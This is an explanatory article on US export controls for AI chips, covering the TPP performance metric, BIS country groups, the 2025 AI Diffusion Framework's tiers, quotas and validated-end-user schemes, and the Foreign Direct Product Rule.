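# Ranking countries for access to AI chips: export control tiers and the norm against discrimination

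## What are AI chip export controls, and how do they treat countries differently?

AI chip export controls are rules by which a government decides which buyers abroad may have the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has the most far-reaching controls, and their terms vary by country. Under its 2023 rules, buyers in Tokyo, Hanoi and Beijing could face three different procedures for ordering the same chip. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the AI Diffusion Framework, which placed the world's countries in three tiers of access. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework, and in November 2026 it issued a rule removing most of the text. The same rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,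 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States no longer uses the three tiers, but it still sets different terms for different countries, as it did long before the Framework.

### What the chips do

The computation in a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip does many of these multiplications at once, which makes it far faster at this job than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, chips of its generation still power some of the largest American AI data centres.

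A single chip is of little use to anyone building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. For a training run that takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, one H100, which performs at best about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, would need roughly 3,200 years. Twenty thousand of them, linked together, would need about two months (longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data). Running a finished model for millions of users also takes many chips, since every answer requires computation. The controls are therefore about compute, the total processing power that someone can bring together, and a regulator worries more about a shipment of thousands of chips than about a single one.

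### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. BIS's *Part 738* sets out the regulations' central list, the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories ranging from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each item on the list has a code, such as 3A090 for AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The code and the destination together determine whether an exporter needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The buyer may also need a licence to send the goods on to a third country or transfer them to someone else in the same country.

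Some sales qualify for a licence exception, which *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), by the Congressional Research Service analysts McLoughlin and Fergusson, describes as a standing authorisation to ship goods that would otherwise need a licence, provided the sale meets stated conditions. The exporter certifies that the sale meets them. An exception is much better for a buyer than a licence that BIS is likely to grant, because there is no wait and no official examines the deal beforehand.

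Where no exception applies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges the application under a review policy announced in advance. In a case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular buyer and use. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, and under a presumption of approval, they expect to approve unless they find a reason to refuse. The policy can also depend on the destination country. For example, an older BIS notice on goods controlled for national security reasons placed a heavier burden on exporters to a list of countries. BIS would approve a sale to a listed country if it found, case by case, that the goods were for civilian use or would not add significantly to the country's military potential. It would approve a sale to any other country unless there was a significant risk of the goods ending up in a listed one.

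A government can change how it reviews licence applications without changing which exports need a licence. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) adopted case-by-case review for certain commercially available AI chips going to China and Macau, but exporters still needed a licence for them.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The Compute Law Blog restates the formula in the regulations:

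TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs, in trillions per second. The score doubles this figure because each step counts as two operations, then multiplies it by bit length, the size of the numbers the chip is handling. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives the same result. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* calculates a score of 20,800 for a rival chip, AMD's MI325X, from 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from changing the score much by quoting speeds for smaller numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but halving the bit length cancels the gain.

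The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set the main threshold, a TPP of 4,800, in October 2023. An H100 scores more than three times that. A second test covers data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 and have at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of chip. Without it, a buyer could get round the first test by ordering more, smaller chips, since ten chips at 1,600 have the same total raw performance as one at 16,000. Neither test depends on how the buyer plans to use the chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even a general-purpose processor would need a licence if it met the thresholds.

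### Sorting countries before AI

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on which goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Members could block one another's exports, a power they do not have under CoCom's looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Two years after CoCom closed, the Clinton administration also used tiers to set countries' access to the most powerful computers of the time. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, describes four tiers. The 28 countries in tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a licence. The 106 countries in tier 2, including South Korea, South Africa and those of Latin America, needed licences only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per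 second, the measure of performance then in use). Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and most of the Middle East. Civilian buyers there needed licences above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers above 2,000. The seven countries in tier 4, including Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

The thresholds became outdated as ordinary computers got faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson record that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Governments also moved countries between tiers as politics changed, and in January 2001 President Clinton merged the top two tiers. South Korea was once in tier 2 and India in tier 3, but both are now on the most favoured of BIS's lists.

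Those lists are the Country Groups in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, and five of them matter for chips. Countries in A:5, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described in a rule on drones as "certain U.S. partners and allies", can use more licence exceptions than any others. A:6 is a shorter list, including Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, whose members have some of the same privileges. D:1 lists countries of concern for national security, D:4 those of concern for missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. A country can be on several lists at once. China is on D:1, D:4 and D:5, and Israel is on A:6 and D:4.

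The State Department, which runs the arms embargoes, decides which countries belong on D:5. BIS copies its list, sometimes late. The State Department removed Cambodia in November 2025, and BIS followed in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* (2026).

The United Arab Emirates illustrates what changing a country's list does in practice. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country from D:4 to A:5. An American company can now use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at a trade fair in the Emirates, which it could not do before. But BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips, except where the buyers and users are the Emirati government or companies on an approved list.

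### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The modern controls on AI chips began in October 2022 and targeted China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses as the reasons. The rule required exporters to have a licence to send China the most powerful chips, as measured by an earlier version of TPP together with the speed at which a chip exchanged data with others. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips.

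A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had found that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train models nearly as well as the covered ones, which led to the new thresholds. It had also found that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries abroad and using data centres outside China, so it extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to every country in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. The table shows what this meant for a local company ordering H100s.

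| List | Some members | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Germany, Japan, India | No | – |
| A:6 | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan | No | – |
| D:1 (not on D:5 or A lists) | Vietnam, Kazakhstan | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| D:4 (not on D:5 or A lists) | Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| D:5, and Macau | China, Russia, Haiti | Yes | Presumption of denial |

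Exports to countries on none of these lists, such as Brazil and Kenya, did not need a licence either. BIS created an exception for somewhat weaker chips that let exporters ship them even to China after notifying the agency and waiting 25 days for an objection.

The controls were extended by company as well as by country. Under the headquarters test, an exporter needs a licence to send controlled chips to any company that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the company operates. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) counted 22 embargoed countries at the time, plus Macau. A German company with a data centre in Frankfurt can therefore buy H100s without a licence, but if a Shanghai-based group has a data centre on the same street, its supplier must apply for one, without the presumption of approval that a Saudi company would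 get. Sending the chips to a German company's laboratory in Shanghai also requires a licence, because of the destination.

This is blunter than the 1996 approach, which at least set different limits for civilian and military buyers in China. When commenters on the 2022 rule defended the benefits of trade with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which deliberately joins civilian industry to the armed forces, had made it much harder to tell which sales would serve only civilian ends. If officials cannot tell the buyers apart, they can still restrict sales by country. That is a serious argument about China, but it applies much less obviously to Haiti, which faces the same presumption of denial because it is under a State Department arms embargo.

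### Risk or favour

A licensing system has to distinguish between buyers, because treating them all alike would mean refusing or approving everyone, which hardly anybody on either side wants. The dispute is over which distinctions are justified, and the official reasons for placing countries in tiers have long been mixed. GAO described export control as "managing risk", and found that officials had used six criteria to fill the tiers of 1996. Five bear on risk fairly directly: weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of a country's own export controls, UN sanctions and past licensing history. The other was "overall relations with the United States". GAO also found that the government had not analysed the threat from selling the computers to countries of concern. The Defense Department objected that it had considered the risks, but gave GAO no new documents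 to show how.

Thirty years later, the reasons for ranking countries are still similarly mixed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security promoted the United Arab Emirates, it cited the country's system for controlling sensitive trade, which bears on risk. It also cited help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. A military partnership may help an official judge where a chip will end up, but it is harder to see how the investment would.

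Defenders of the ranking say it reflects risk. They argue that chips sent to some countries are more likely to reach hostile armed forces or smugglers, and that this justifies unequal rules. Critics say the ranking reflects favour, shaped by alliances, money and bargaining power. In their view, people lose access because of their government's standing in Washington, regardless of what they would have done with the chips.

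## What did the 2025 AI Diffusion Framework give each tier of countries?

Until January 2025, companies in Poland, Brazil or India could order H100s without asking the US government, because US rules required licences only for countries on certain lists. The AI Diffusion Framework extended the licence requirement to every country, but offered exceptions, quotas and vetting schemes that let some buyers avoid the licence or count on getting one. A country's tier determined which of these its companies could use.

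The main obligations never took effect. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the rule into force on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet some security standards. Before the May deadline, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the new requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies could use the new exceptions from the start, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. But BIS never enforced the caps, so estimates of what they would have cost are projections.

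### The favoured list

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the regulation's text under *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Exporters needed a licence to send any chip above BIS's main thresholds, or a computer containing one, to any country. Foreign owners also needed a licence to pass on these chips or computers within a country. Weaker chips stayed under the 2023 rules. An exception let companies ship powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

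The framework required a licence from everyone but then exempted many. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, a paper for the research firm Rhodium Group, see this as a source of leverage for BIS. A data-centre company that wanted an exemption would have to track its chips around the world and report on them regularly, which BIS could not easily have demanded of companies that needed nothing from it.

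The most generous exemption was a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The regulation has no numbered tiers, but commentators call the countries listed for this exception Tier 1. Besides the United States, Tier 1 had ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), Norway and the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

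To use AIA, a buyer had to be located in one of these countries, and both it and its ultimate parent company had to be headquartered in one. This excluded an Indian company's data centre in Tokyo as well as a Japanese company's data centre in Delhi. An eligible buyer could order as many chips as it liked, but had to sign a single certificate. In it, the buyer promised, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies outside the list or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP or more, about 16,000 H100s.

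### Small orders and factories

Two other exceptions were open to buyers in every country outside Tier 3. One of them, Low Processing Performance (LPP), allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. The supplier had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, and the buyer had to report when it reached its limit for the year.

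For a university or a young company, 1,700 H100s is a lot. They would cost more than $40 million at roughly $25,000 each, the price implied by *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a February 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The exception also improved access for some countries. Saudi and Kazakh buyers had needed a licence for even a single H100 since 2023, and CSIS counts parts of the Middle East and Central Asia among the places that stood to gain.

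The exception for Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) let private companies receive chips to develop, produce or store them, provided the final customers were outside the embargoed countries and Macau. Chips often pass through several countries for packaging, testing and assembly into servers before they reach a customer, and the worldwide licence requirement would otherwise have applied at each stop. The companies handling the shipments had to record the chips entering and leaving each facility and update those records at least every six months. A factory in Malaysia could therefore have assembled servers containing far more H100s than Malaysian data centres could buy.

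### The country allocation

A Tier 2 buyer that wanted more than the small-order limit had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licences it had granted for that country reached a total of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. It would then refuse further applications. Chips delivered before 2025 and small orders under LPP did not count toward the country's total. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country.

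The allocation was first come, first served, so private companies might have used all of it before a national project was ready to order. The regulation did limit hoarding. Applicants had to show a purchase order, BIS would generally license only the quantity on it, and the licence would usually last one year instead of the normal four.

*The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, whatever its size. This treated states equally but their inhabitants unequally, since India's allocation came to one H100 for every 29,000 people and Malta's to one for every 11. A flat number makes some sense if the purpose was to limit how large a cluster any one country could build, but it is hard to defend as a way of sharing out a useful technology.

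A government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), by giving assurances to the United States. The regulation did not specify what those assurances had to include. Goujon and colleagues describe the condition as aligning with US chip controls, and they point out that the rule gave Tier 2 countries no path into Tier 1. The regulation included a list of countries that had given assurances, but the list was empty when BIS published it.

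### Validated companies

A country could have ended up with far more than its allocation of 50,000 H100s. In an example from BIS's questions and answers, the chips a company buys under ordinary licences count towards its host country's allocation. Once BIS approves the company as a validated end user, it gets its own allocation and its chips no longer count towards the country's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, is therefore a little misleading when it describes the country allocation as a cap on the computing power that could go to any one state.

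A company based anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply to become a national validated end user (NVEU). It needed a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to build, and the regulation capped what it could install there. The cap was 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, equal to 40,000 H100s. It rose to 100,000 H100s by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The regulation did not limit how many companies could qualify in a country, so three companies could together have installed 960,000 H100s in Malaysia by 2027 if BIS had approved each of them.

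To get approval, the company had to run data centres that met FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and had no windows in the server areas. It had to report its chips twice a year, give BIS a list of its customers and allow on-site inspections of its records. It also had to show that it could tell if chips had left the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach them from nearby servers. And it had to stop depending on AI chips and advanced network equipment from companies based in the embargoed countries. CSIS expected this to be expensive for operators that had bought Chinese equipment because it was cheap.

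Even a company that did all this depended on its government. National validation required an arrangement between that government and the United States, and if either side cancelled it, the company could lose its status. Vetting let the United States judge companies individually, but a careful company could still fail because its country was on bad terms with Washington.

Universal validated end users (UVEUs) had easier terms. Only companies based in Tier 1 could apply. One authorisation covered every country outside Tier 3, and BIS aimed to decide a complete application within 30 days. A UVEU could install no more than 25% of its AI computing power in countries outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American UVEU also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

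| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | Companies located and based in Tier 1 | None | No limit |
| LPP | Any buyer outside Tier 3 | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Licence within the country allocation | Buyers in Tier 2 | 790 million TPP per country to the end of 2027 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user | Vetted companies based outside Tier 3 | 633 million TPP, rising to 5,064 million, per company per country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
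| Universal validated end user | Vetted companies based in Tier 1 | 25% of its computing power outside Tier 1, 7% in any one country there | Depends on the company |

### Tier 3

Tier 3 consisted of the countries in Country Group D:5, plus Macau. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them, including Afghanistan, China, Haiti, Lebanon, Russia and Zimbabwe. BIS would presume denial of any application, however small the order. Buyers there had no access to AIA, LPP, ACM or either kind of validation. Under the headquarters test, companies based in Tier 3 faced the same presumption wherever they operated.

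Most of this was already policy under the 2023 rules, and the older exception for certain weaker chips remained. The Framework had moved the licence requirement for serving these companies outside Tier 3 to a different part of the regulations, so BIS's retreat in May 2025 caused some confusion about whether suppliers still needed a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports guidance from BIS that the requirement still applied.

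The countries whose position changed most were in Tier 2, and they had started from different places.

| Some buyers' countries | 2023 rules for H100s | The Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No licence | No licence and no cap |
| Poland, India, Singapore, Brazil | No licence | No licence for small orders; above that, a licence and a cap |
| Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan | Licence for any number, with a presumption of approval | No licence for small orders; above that, a licence and a cap |
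| China, Russia, Haiti | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

India and Poland, both on the favoured A:5 list, now had the same terms as Vietnam.

### Closed models

The Framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, which BIS had not done before. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The control applied to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. CSIS estimates that this is about ten times the computation used to train GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

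Models with openly published weights were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Guarding a closed model would have achieved little if anyone could download a stronger one. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever somebody released a more powerful open model.

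BIS also used the Tier 1 list to control model weights. A company based in Tier 1 could store its weights in any country outside Tier 3 without a licence, if the building met the security standards. BIS would presume denial for recipients based outside Tier 1, so a Swiss laboratory and a Russian one faced the same review policy if they asked for a copy of a model. For chips, by contrast, the Swiss laboratory could expect approval within its country's allocation. A new version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule extended the control to weights that companies produced abroad using chips subject to US rules.

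The framework set a matching limit on training. Validated companies needed permission to train a model above the threshold outside Tier 1, or to rent chips to a company based outside Tier 1 for training such a model. They could adapt an existing model if the extra training took no more than 25% of the original operations. They could also let customers anywhere outside Tier 3 use a finished model over a network. The Swiss laboratory could therefore have used an American model remotely, but it could not have kept a copy or easily rented the chips to train an equally capable model.

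These limits fit the aim that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, gave in BIS's announcement, which was to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. CSIS describes the objective as keeping Tier 2 at least a generation behind. That is a wider aim than stopping chips from reaching China. An official worried only about smuggling would have no reason to object to a Swiss company training a large model in Zurich on chips that never left the building. An official worried that model weights are easy to copy and steal could also want fewer places to produce them.

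### One order, three data centres

Suppose a German company wants 60,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 949 million, for its data centre in Germany. A Polish company wants the same number for each of its two data centres, one in Poland and one in Germany. Under the 2023 rules, none of these exports would have needed a licence.

The German company could use AIA. It would sign the certificate, and its supplier would send it to BIS because the order exceeded 253 million TPP. The supplier could then ship the chips.

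In Poland, BIS would approve only about 50,000 chips of the same order, even if nobody else in the country had bought any under licence since the start of 2025. By also buying up to the small-order limit in each of the three years, the company could reach roughly 55,000. To get all 60,000 under licence, it would need the Polish government to give assurances and BIS to raise the country's allocation, and other Polish buyers would then have only what was left. Otherwise it could seek national validation, whose ceiling of 949.5 million TPP for the second quarter of 2025 was just high enough for its order.

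The data centre that the Polish company owns in Germany is harder to classify. AIA is not available because the owner is based outside Tier 1, so the supplier has to apply for a licence. Two clauses of the regulation cover this order. One provides a presumption of approval, without a cap, for chips going to a Tier 1 country, and the next applies the country allocation to buyers based outside Tier 1. The presumption of approval probably applies, because BIS planned to count allocations by the destination of the chips and Germany had no allocation. National validation for Germany would have avoided the question.

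A Tier 1 cloud company could itself have put the 60,000 H100s in Poland only if they made up no more than 7% of its computing power, which means it would have needed the equivalent of about 860,000 worldwide. A medium-sized German or Canadian company would have had far fewer, so in practice this route favoured the biggest American cloud companies.

### What Tier 2 would have lost

The world's AI computing power was already very concentrated when BIS wrote these limits. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in February 2025 that the United States had more than 50% of AI data-centre capacity and Tier 1 had more than 75%. The limits on universal validated end users, half in the United States and three quarters in Tier 1, were close to these shares, so they would have done more to stop computing power from spreading than to move it.

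It was about to spread, at least to a few countries. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected about 3,500 by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the newest AI chips. For comparison, 50,000 H100s need roughly 70 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of servers and cooling. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis compared the roughly three gigawatts Malaysia was adding with Meta's total worldwide capacity at the beginning of 2024.

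India came next on CSIS's list, with about 3,000 megawatts planned. In Indonesia, a single campus could grow to 500 megawatts. In Brazil, one company was expanding a site in São Paulo beyond 350 megawatts and proposing another of 4,750. In the United Arab Emirates, the AI company G42 and its data-centre business Khazna planned 406 megawatts. Filling any of these projects with AI chips bought under ordinary licences would have required several times a country's allocation. In Singapore, by contrast, a shortage of electricity already limited how much could be built.

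These figures are arguably upper limits on the loss. They describe plans, and CSIS observes that most of the larger Gulf projects had not begun site preparation. Much of the planned capacity belonged to American cloud companies or would have been leased to them, and their chips would not have counted towards a country's allocation once BIS had validated the companies. CSIS considered India better protected than Malaysia for this reason. Some of Malaysia's growth was business that the United States particularly wanted to prevent, as CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. The CSIS and ChinaTalk estimates for Malaysia both come from SemiAnalysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

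Universal validation would not have allowed every American project, however. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would probably put the company over the 7% limit for any one country.

The allocation would also have covered fewer chips as their performance improved. CSIS calculates, using performance figures from *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), that 50,000 H100s are equivalent in TPP to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s. If performance kept doubling every 1.9 years, the allocation would cover only about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. The ceiling of 320,000 H100s for a national validated company would likewise cover only 84,400 GB300s.

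The cap, which CSIS describes as shrinking, would have allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful, but the same total processing power. As BIS measures it, 13,200 GB300s have the same total processing power as 50,000 H100s, with fewer machines to house. The cap would have become tighter relative to the rest of the world, because companies in Tier 1 could buy more computing power with every generation while the Tier 2 total stayed fixed until the end of 2027. The allocation was still substantial in early 2025. A company that held all 50,000 H100s and ran them together at peak speed could have performed 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks. By 2027 the same cluster would have been much smaller relative to the largest American ones.

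Defenders of the rule replied that this concerned only a handful of countries, and the evidence on capacity mostly supports them. By CSIS's count, only four Tier 2 countries had more than 1,000 megawatts of AI data centres planned, compared with nine of the eighteen countries in Tier 1. Tier 2 had well over a hundred other countries, and most of them had no prospect of installing 50,000 H100s by 2027. They could have met much of their demand through small orders. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, also judged that the quotas were high enough to have little effect in the short run, even for European countries.

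CSIS answers that telling a country it may not try is different from telling it that it was never going to win. This is a fair objection to the rule, but it describes a different kind of loss from the one Malaysia or India would have faced, which was large and measurable. A country like Kenya or Uruguay would mainly have been given a lower official standing and a limit on its later ambitions, with some paperwork for the occasional large order.

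The framework could have reduced local ownership of chips even where it did not reduce the number of chips. CSIS describes a developer that has borrowed heavily to build a data centre and must start repaying the loan while it waits for BIS validation. An American cloud company that already has universal validation can fill the building at once, so the developer leases the building to that company. The country still has its data centre, and local businesses can rent computing power there, but a foreign company owns the chips and decides who may use them.

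The tiers would also have divided the European Union, with 10 members in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2. MERICS suggests that a cloud company serving Austrian customers might have put its data centre in Germany, where it would not need a licence. That holds for a company headquartered in Tier 1, but an Austrian company would have failed AIA's headquarters condition in Germany too, so it would still have needed a licence that its German competitor did not.

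## How can the United States control chips made in other countries?

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the manufacturer TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A finished chip can go from there to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States, so a rule covering only shipments from US territory would miss most of the world's AI chips. It would also leave foreign designers free to sell to the buyers Nvidia had to turn away. The United States deals with both problems through the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which brings foreign-made goods under its export controls if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment.

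The FDPR is several rules, which BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out in separate paragraphs. Each paragraph applies to particular goods and to particular destinations or buyers. Paragraph (h) covers AI chips and the computers that contain them.

### The two tests

A foreign-made chip falls under paragraph (h) if it passes a product test and a destination test. To pass the product test, it must be on the control list as an AI chip, which for most data-centre chips means a TPP of at least 4,800. It must also have one of two connections to the United States.

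One way a foreign-made chip can qualify is as the "direct product" of American technology or software on a specified list. The list has 27 codes in the January 2025 text reproduced by AGORA. An H100 would normally qualify this way because Nvidia's design technology is American.

A chip also qualifies if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself a direct product of listed American technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The equipment can come from any country. For example, chips qualify if they are made with an etching machine that a Japanese company built using listed American technology. The chips need not contain any American parts. The FDPR differs here from BIS's "de minimis" rules, which depend on how much controlled American content a foreign product contains and generally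 exempt products with little of it.

The destination test depends on where the seller knows, or has reason to know, the chip is going. Until January 2025, a chip met the test only if it was going to a country or company for which the 2023 rules required a licence. Since then, a chip going anywhere in the world has met the test.

A chip that passes both tests is "subject to the EAR", BIS's phrase for goods covered by the Export Administration Regulations. Whether the seller needs a licence then depends on the ordinary rules for the chip, the destination and the buyer.

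### A German chip for a Malaysian buyer

Suppose a company in Munich designs an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000, using only its own technology and European software. It pays a factory in Taiwan to make 5,000 of them and sells them to a Malaysian data-centre company. The factory uses American machines to etch the silicon.

The chip is powerful enough to be on the control list. Its design used no listed American technology or software, but the factory etched it with machines that are direct products of American technology, and etching is essential to making a chip. The chip therefore meets the product test. One such machine would be enough, even if every other machine in the factory came from Europe or Japan.

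In November 2024, the sale would still have been outside US jurisdiction unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company, because the 2023 rules required no licence for Malaysia. In January 2025, the chips came under US rules. At 40 million TPP, the order was too big for the Framework's small-order exception, so it would formally have needed a licence from May, although BIS never enforced that requirement.

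Since November 2026 the sale has needed a licence again, this time because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Malaysia as one of five countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. The factory in Taiwan would need US permission before sending a German company's chips to a Malaysian customer. If the customer were Kenyan, the chips would still be subject to US rules, but the sale would not ordinarily need a licence.

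### From one company to the whole world

The oldest FDPR covers goods that are controlled for national security reasons, made from certain American technology, and going to D:1 countries or a few others under US embargoes. The rule became much more powerful in 2020, when BIS used it against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. At first the Huawei rule covered chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made for it. That August, BIS extended it to chips that Huawei bought from other companies, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

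The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* notes that the Huawei version of the rule targeted a specific company. It applied anywhere in the world if Huawei was a party to the sale, and BIS could extend it by adding names to a list. In 2022, BIS used the same method against Chinese organisations it suspected of working on advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction.

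After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS wrote an FDPR that applied to the whole of Russia. It covered foreign-made versions of nearly everything on the Commerce Control List, and CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, called it "the Huawei rule on steroids". A second, stricter rule covered Russian military buyers. Under BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), almost no licence exceptions applied to these buyers, and officials would deny every application. According to BIS's answers to exporters, from September 2022 it could also treat companies in other countries as Russian military buyers if they supported Russia's armed forces.

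The AI chip rule dates from October 2022 and initially covered chips going to China. A year later, BIS extended it to more destinations to match the new licence requirements for the D groups. A companion rule covered goods for Chinese supercomputers.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a third way to pass the product test, for chipmaking machines that contain something made with American equipment. BIS had found that Chinese factories of concern were still buying foreign machines that were built with American technology or contained chips made with it. Suppose an American tool helps make a simple controller chip in Taiwan, a South Korean company puts that chip in a machine for coating silicon, and a Chinese factory orders the machine. If the machine is of a listed type, the controller chip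 is enough to bring it under US rules.

Six weeks later, according to the law firm Covington, the AI Diffusion Framework extended the AI chip rule to every destination. In November 2026 BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the FDPR's worldwide scope. Most of the chips now covered need no licence, but keeping them covered makes further restrictions easier. The November rule allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries to the five it names, and foreign-made chips going to any country added will already be subject to US rules. The worldwide scope also makes it easier to control particular uses of foreign-made chips, as the November rule does by restricting the rental of computing power to Chinese companies.

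### The rule's own country lists

Some versions of the FDPR exempt exporters in named countries. BIS gave different reasons for these exemptions than for the Framework's tiers, so the two are worth comparing.

To be exempt from the FDPR under the Russia rules, a country had to commit to "substantially similar" controls. A German company selling a foreign-made machine to Russia would therefore be regulated by the German authorities and would not also need a US licence under the FDPR. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Excluded Countries* (2022) describes the exemption as the result of the commitment, and the dates when countries were added support this. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* lists the first group, added in early March 2022, as the 27 members of the European Union plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. South Korea joined them about a week later. Iceland,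 Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland followed in April, and Taiwan in February 2023, which brought the total to 38.

The list includes Switzerland and Austria, although both are neutral, and omits Turkey, a NATO member that had declined to join the sanctions. The condition was political, since it rewarded governments for adopting an American policy towards Russia. But it was also closely related to the risk that a country's exporters would sell Russia what American companies could not, and a government could meet the condition by changing its own laws.

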